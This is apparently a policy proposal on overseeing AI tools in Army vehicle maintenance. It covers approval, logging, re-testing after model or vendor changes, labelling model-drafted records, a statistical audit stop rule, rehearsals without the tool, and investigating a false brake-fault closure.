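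The people who sign maintenance records and plans should stay the same. Army policy already makes commanders responsible for what their units do, and a separate "AI sign-off" would let a mechanic or an officer feel less responsible. The tool itself should be approved by one officer who neither developed it nor would have less work because of it. The approval should cover one use, one version and one list of equipment, and it should lapse after a year so that somebody has to review the evidence again.

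Logs are necessary because the database changes every day, and without them nobody can reconstruct what the tool read. Logs about a part should be kept for as long as the part is in service. The depot that overhauled the Marine KC-130T's propeller kept its work documents for two years, but a blade broke six years after the overhaul.

The stop conditions differ because a brigade produces thousands of summaries a month, enough to estimate an error rate, but only a few dozen plans. For plans and tactical advice, a single failure that gets past every check is likely to be the only warning that comes in time to act.

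### When the model, the instructions or the manuals change

An approval covers only the version of the tool that was tested. Developers can change how a tool behaves without changing how it looks, and even small changes can affect its reliability. In Asgari and colleagues' study of clinical notes, one revision of the instructions given to the model nearly doubled the number of major omissions. Each kind of change therefore needs its own re-test.

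| Change | Re-test |
|---|---|
| New model or new vendor | Everything, on fresh cases, then the reviewers' catch rate |
| New instructions to the model | Every type of serious failure, on fresh cases |
| New or revised manual | Questions on the changed pages, and on whatever the old edition got wrong |
| New search settings | Whether the search finds the right page, and whether the tool declines when there is none |
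| New form or fault codes in the database | Open, deferred and closed faults |
| No announced change | The same 50 cases every week |

The weekly cases are meant to detect unannounced changes. If a tool suddenly fails several cases that it has passed for months, something has probably changed, and the unit should ask the vendor what it was. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* similarly proposes that the Pentagon run its own tests and continue to benchmark systems after it buys them. The White House requires government approval for material changes by a vendor, but the unit may never hear of an approval given in Washington, so its own agreement should require written notice before each change.

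The largest change to a tool is a new vendor, and military networks gained several in 2026. The Arms Control Association reports that in February and March the Pentagon took coercive action against Anthropic, which had refused contract changes that removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. On 1 May the department raised the number of frontier AI vendors authorized for its highest-classification networks from one to eight, according to Kane and Chaudhry. The June memorandum also directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, and limits waivers to a year. An accurate tool can therefore lose its model for reasons unrelated to its accuracy.

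Suppose the fictional battalion's summary tool switches to a model from another company. The screen looks the same, and the new model ranks higher on public benchmarks. Testers first run both models on the 1,197 old cases. The new model passes 14 that the old one failed and fails four that the old one passed, so it is better overall. But in all four new failures, the summary omits a steering fault, and supervisors have spent a year learning to look for wrong part numbers. The tool's instructions may be part of the cause, since developers tuned them to the old model.

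The old cases are only for this comparison. Approval depends on fresh cases, as it did the first time. If each of 1,197 fresh cases needs five runs and a checker spends a minute on each output, checking takes about 100 hours, or a week's work for three people. That fits within 30 days if the cases already exist. Writing them takes much longer, so the battalion should add some every month and keep them from the developer. The unit stays on the old model until the new one passes, or works without the tool if the old model is no longer available.

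### Marking entries that a model wrote

A model that drafts entries also creates records that other tools will read. Suppose a model writes "replaced brake chamber, checked for leaks" and a tired mechanic accepts it without having checked for leaks. A month later, another tool summarizes the truck's history and presents the leak check as supported by two records, the entry and a weekly report that repeats it, although both came from the model's draft.

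If two mechanics inspect a truck independently and each wrongly passes it 5 percent of the time, both will be wrong about 0.25 percent of the time. If the second record is a model's copy of the first, the chance that both are wrong is still 5 percent, although the file looks twice as well supported.

No official US text on AI testing or adoption described above requires a unit to mark such entries, so these steps are proposals:

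- The database gives each entry an origin field with three values: written by a person, drafted by a model and confirmed by a named person, or written by a model and unconfirmed. Words inside the entry are not enough, because people and programs drop them when they copy text.
- The entry lists the work orders the model drew on, so that a reader can trace it to the original observation.
- Tools may not read unconfirmed entries, and nobody saves a summary as a work order.
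- Two entries count as independent evidence only if two people looked at the vehicle, or if one person's entry matches a record from another source, such as a parts transaction.

Mechanics will approve drafts without checking them if confirming takes only a click. To prevent this, the form can leave blank the facts that only the mechanic knows, such as a torque reading or the result of a leak test, and keep the job open until someone types them in. The model then saves typing on the routine wording but cannot invent the results. The unit can also compare drafts with final entries. If mechanics accept 99 percent of drafts unchanged, either the drafts are excellent or nobody is reading them. The unit can find out which by putting a few deliberate errors into drafts and checking whether mechanics correct them.

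### A stop rule for the monthly audit

Each month, two mechanics who did not review the originals compare 300 randomly chosen outputs with their sources and count the serious errors. They count them before the reviewer's corrections, because the audit measures the tool. Suppose the unit has decided that it can tolerate a serious-error rate of 1 percent, given the review that follows. Three errors are then normal, and chance alone will sometimes produce five or six. The probability of eight or more is

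P(X ≥ 8) = 1 − Σ C(300, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(300−k), for k from 0 to 7

which comes to about 0.011. At a true rate of 1 percent, eight errors would turn up in roughly one month in 90, so eight is good evidence that the tool has become worse, and the unit suspends it. Six or seven errors lead to a second sample of 300 in the same month, which the unit judges by the same rule.

| True rate of serious errors | Average errors in 300 | Chance of six or seven | Chance of eight or more |
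|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.5 | 0.4% | 0.02% |
| 1% | 3 | 7% | 1% |
| 2% | 6 | 30% | 25% |
| 3% | 9 | 21% | 68% |
| 5% | 15 | 1% | 98% |

The suspension rule catches a sudden collapse within a month but is slow to detect a moderate decline. If the error rate doubles to 2 percent, suspension takes four months on average without the second samples. Lowering the threshold from eight errors to six would speed this up, but the unit would then suspend a sound tool about once a year, and staff would soon argue for ignoring the rule. The commander has to choose between slower detection and more false suspensions before the first audit, because it is hard to choose well when an audit has just found eight errors and an exercise is days away.

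The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that auditors find all of them. Eight errors could be one fault counted eight times, so no vehicle should appear in the sample twice. A battalion with 200 vehicles therefore has to pool its audit with the rest of the brigade. If auditors notice only half the errors, the chance that they find at least eight from a tool with a true error rate of 3 percent falls from 68 percent to about 9 percent. Planting a few known errors in the sample measures the share that auditors miss.

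An audit by two people who each check everything takes 100 hours a month at ten minutes an output. A brigade that cannot spare the time should restrict the tool to class 1 uses.

An audit of outputs can also miss problems elsewhere. CNAS (2025), a think tank, warns that technical measures may not match performance in operations. The unit should therefore inspect a few vehicles that supervisors have just released and count the faults that should have kept them parked. If a serious error contributes to an injury, the unit should suspend the tool that day, whatever the count.

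After a suspension, the officer who approved the tool decides whether it returns. The tool can return only if the cause of its errors is known and corrected and it passes a test on new cases. A lower error count the following month is not enough, because a tool with a true error rate of 2 percent will make fewer than eight errors in three months out of four.

### Working without the tool

A commander will not suspend a tool that the unit cannot do without. The Mack Institute's *Generative AI Adoption in the US Military* recommends testing each process with full, partial and no dependence on the tool. Few units have a reason to run the third test until the network fails or a vendor leaves, and by then it is too late to learn much from it.

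The battalion can rehearse a suspension of the tool on one ordinary day a month. Supervisors release vehicles from the database's list of open work orders, mechanics use paper manuals, and planners calculate fuel by hand. The unit records how long the work took and how many errors an inspector found afterwards. If releasing 30 vehicles takes four hours instead of two, the commander knows how many vehicles can leave each day during a suspension. If supervisors have become slower since the previous quarter, they may be losing the skill that the review depends on, a risk that Rosen and Anderson-Samways call deskilling.

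The days worked without the tool also give a fair estimate of its value. If the work takes about as long on those days and has no more errors, the simplest decision is to withdraw the tool.

Suspending a tool can be routine. The Army took VECTOR, a soldier-built tool for promotion boards, offline for a compliance review, and Garciga described this to DefenseScoop as standard practice for new software. Units will report problems more readily if suspensions are handled this way and do not end anyone's project.

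### Investigating an error

When a serious error affects a decision, the investigator can start from Boeing's MEDA form, but the form has no fields for recording a model's part in the event. The proposed fields below are filled in for a false closure on the fictional truck. A supervisor released the truck because the summary reported a new brake chamber as installed when it was still in its box. The driver noticed the falling pressure before leaving.

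| Added field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Error code, and class of the use | False closure, in a class 4 use |
| Versions in use | Model, instructions and manual set, with the date of each |
| What the tool read | Lines 1 to 8, including "Received part, not yet fitted" |
| Origin of the source entry | Written by a person |
| What the supervisor did first | Marked the steering fault but not the brakes |
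| Repeat runs | Same error in 7 of 20 |
| Other outputs at risk | 12 trucks with parts received but not fitted |

The investigator uses the log to decide where to look. If line 8 had never reached the model, the cause would be the search or a limit on how many work orders the tool passes to the model. Here the model received the line and still reported the part as fitted, which points to the model or its instructions. The investigator then reruns the original input rather than asking the model for its reasons. Seven errors in 20 runs indicate a weakness that better instructions or a program reading the status field might correct. No errors in 20 would not show that the tool is reliable, because the true error rate could still be as high as 14 percent.

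The interview matters as much as the log. The supervisor may explain that 60 vehicles had to leave that morning, that the list of open brake faults took a minute to load, or that the summary had been right every day since spring. These are MEDA factors (time pressure, equipment and complacency), and a new model would not remove any of them. The investigator also asks what would have prevented the error, which may be as simple as showing the open work orders first.

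The last field in the form is the most urgent because other trucks may have the same false summary. Before finishing the form, the investigator searches the logs for other vehicles with parts received but not fitted, sends mechanics to inspect all 12, and warns every unit that uses the same version.
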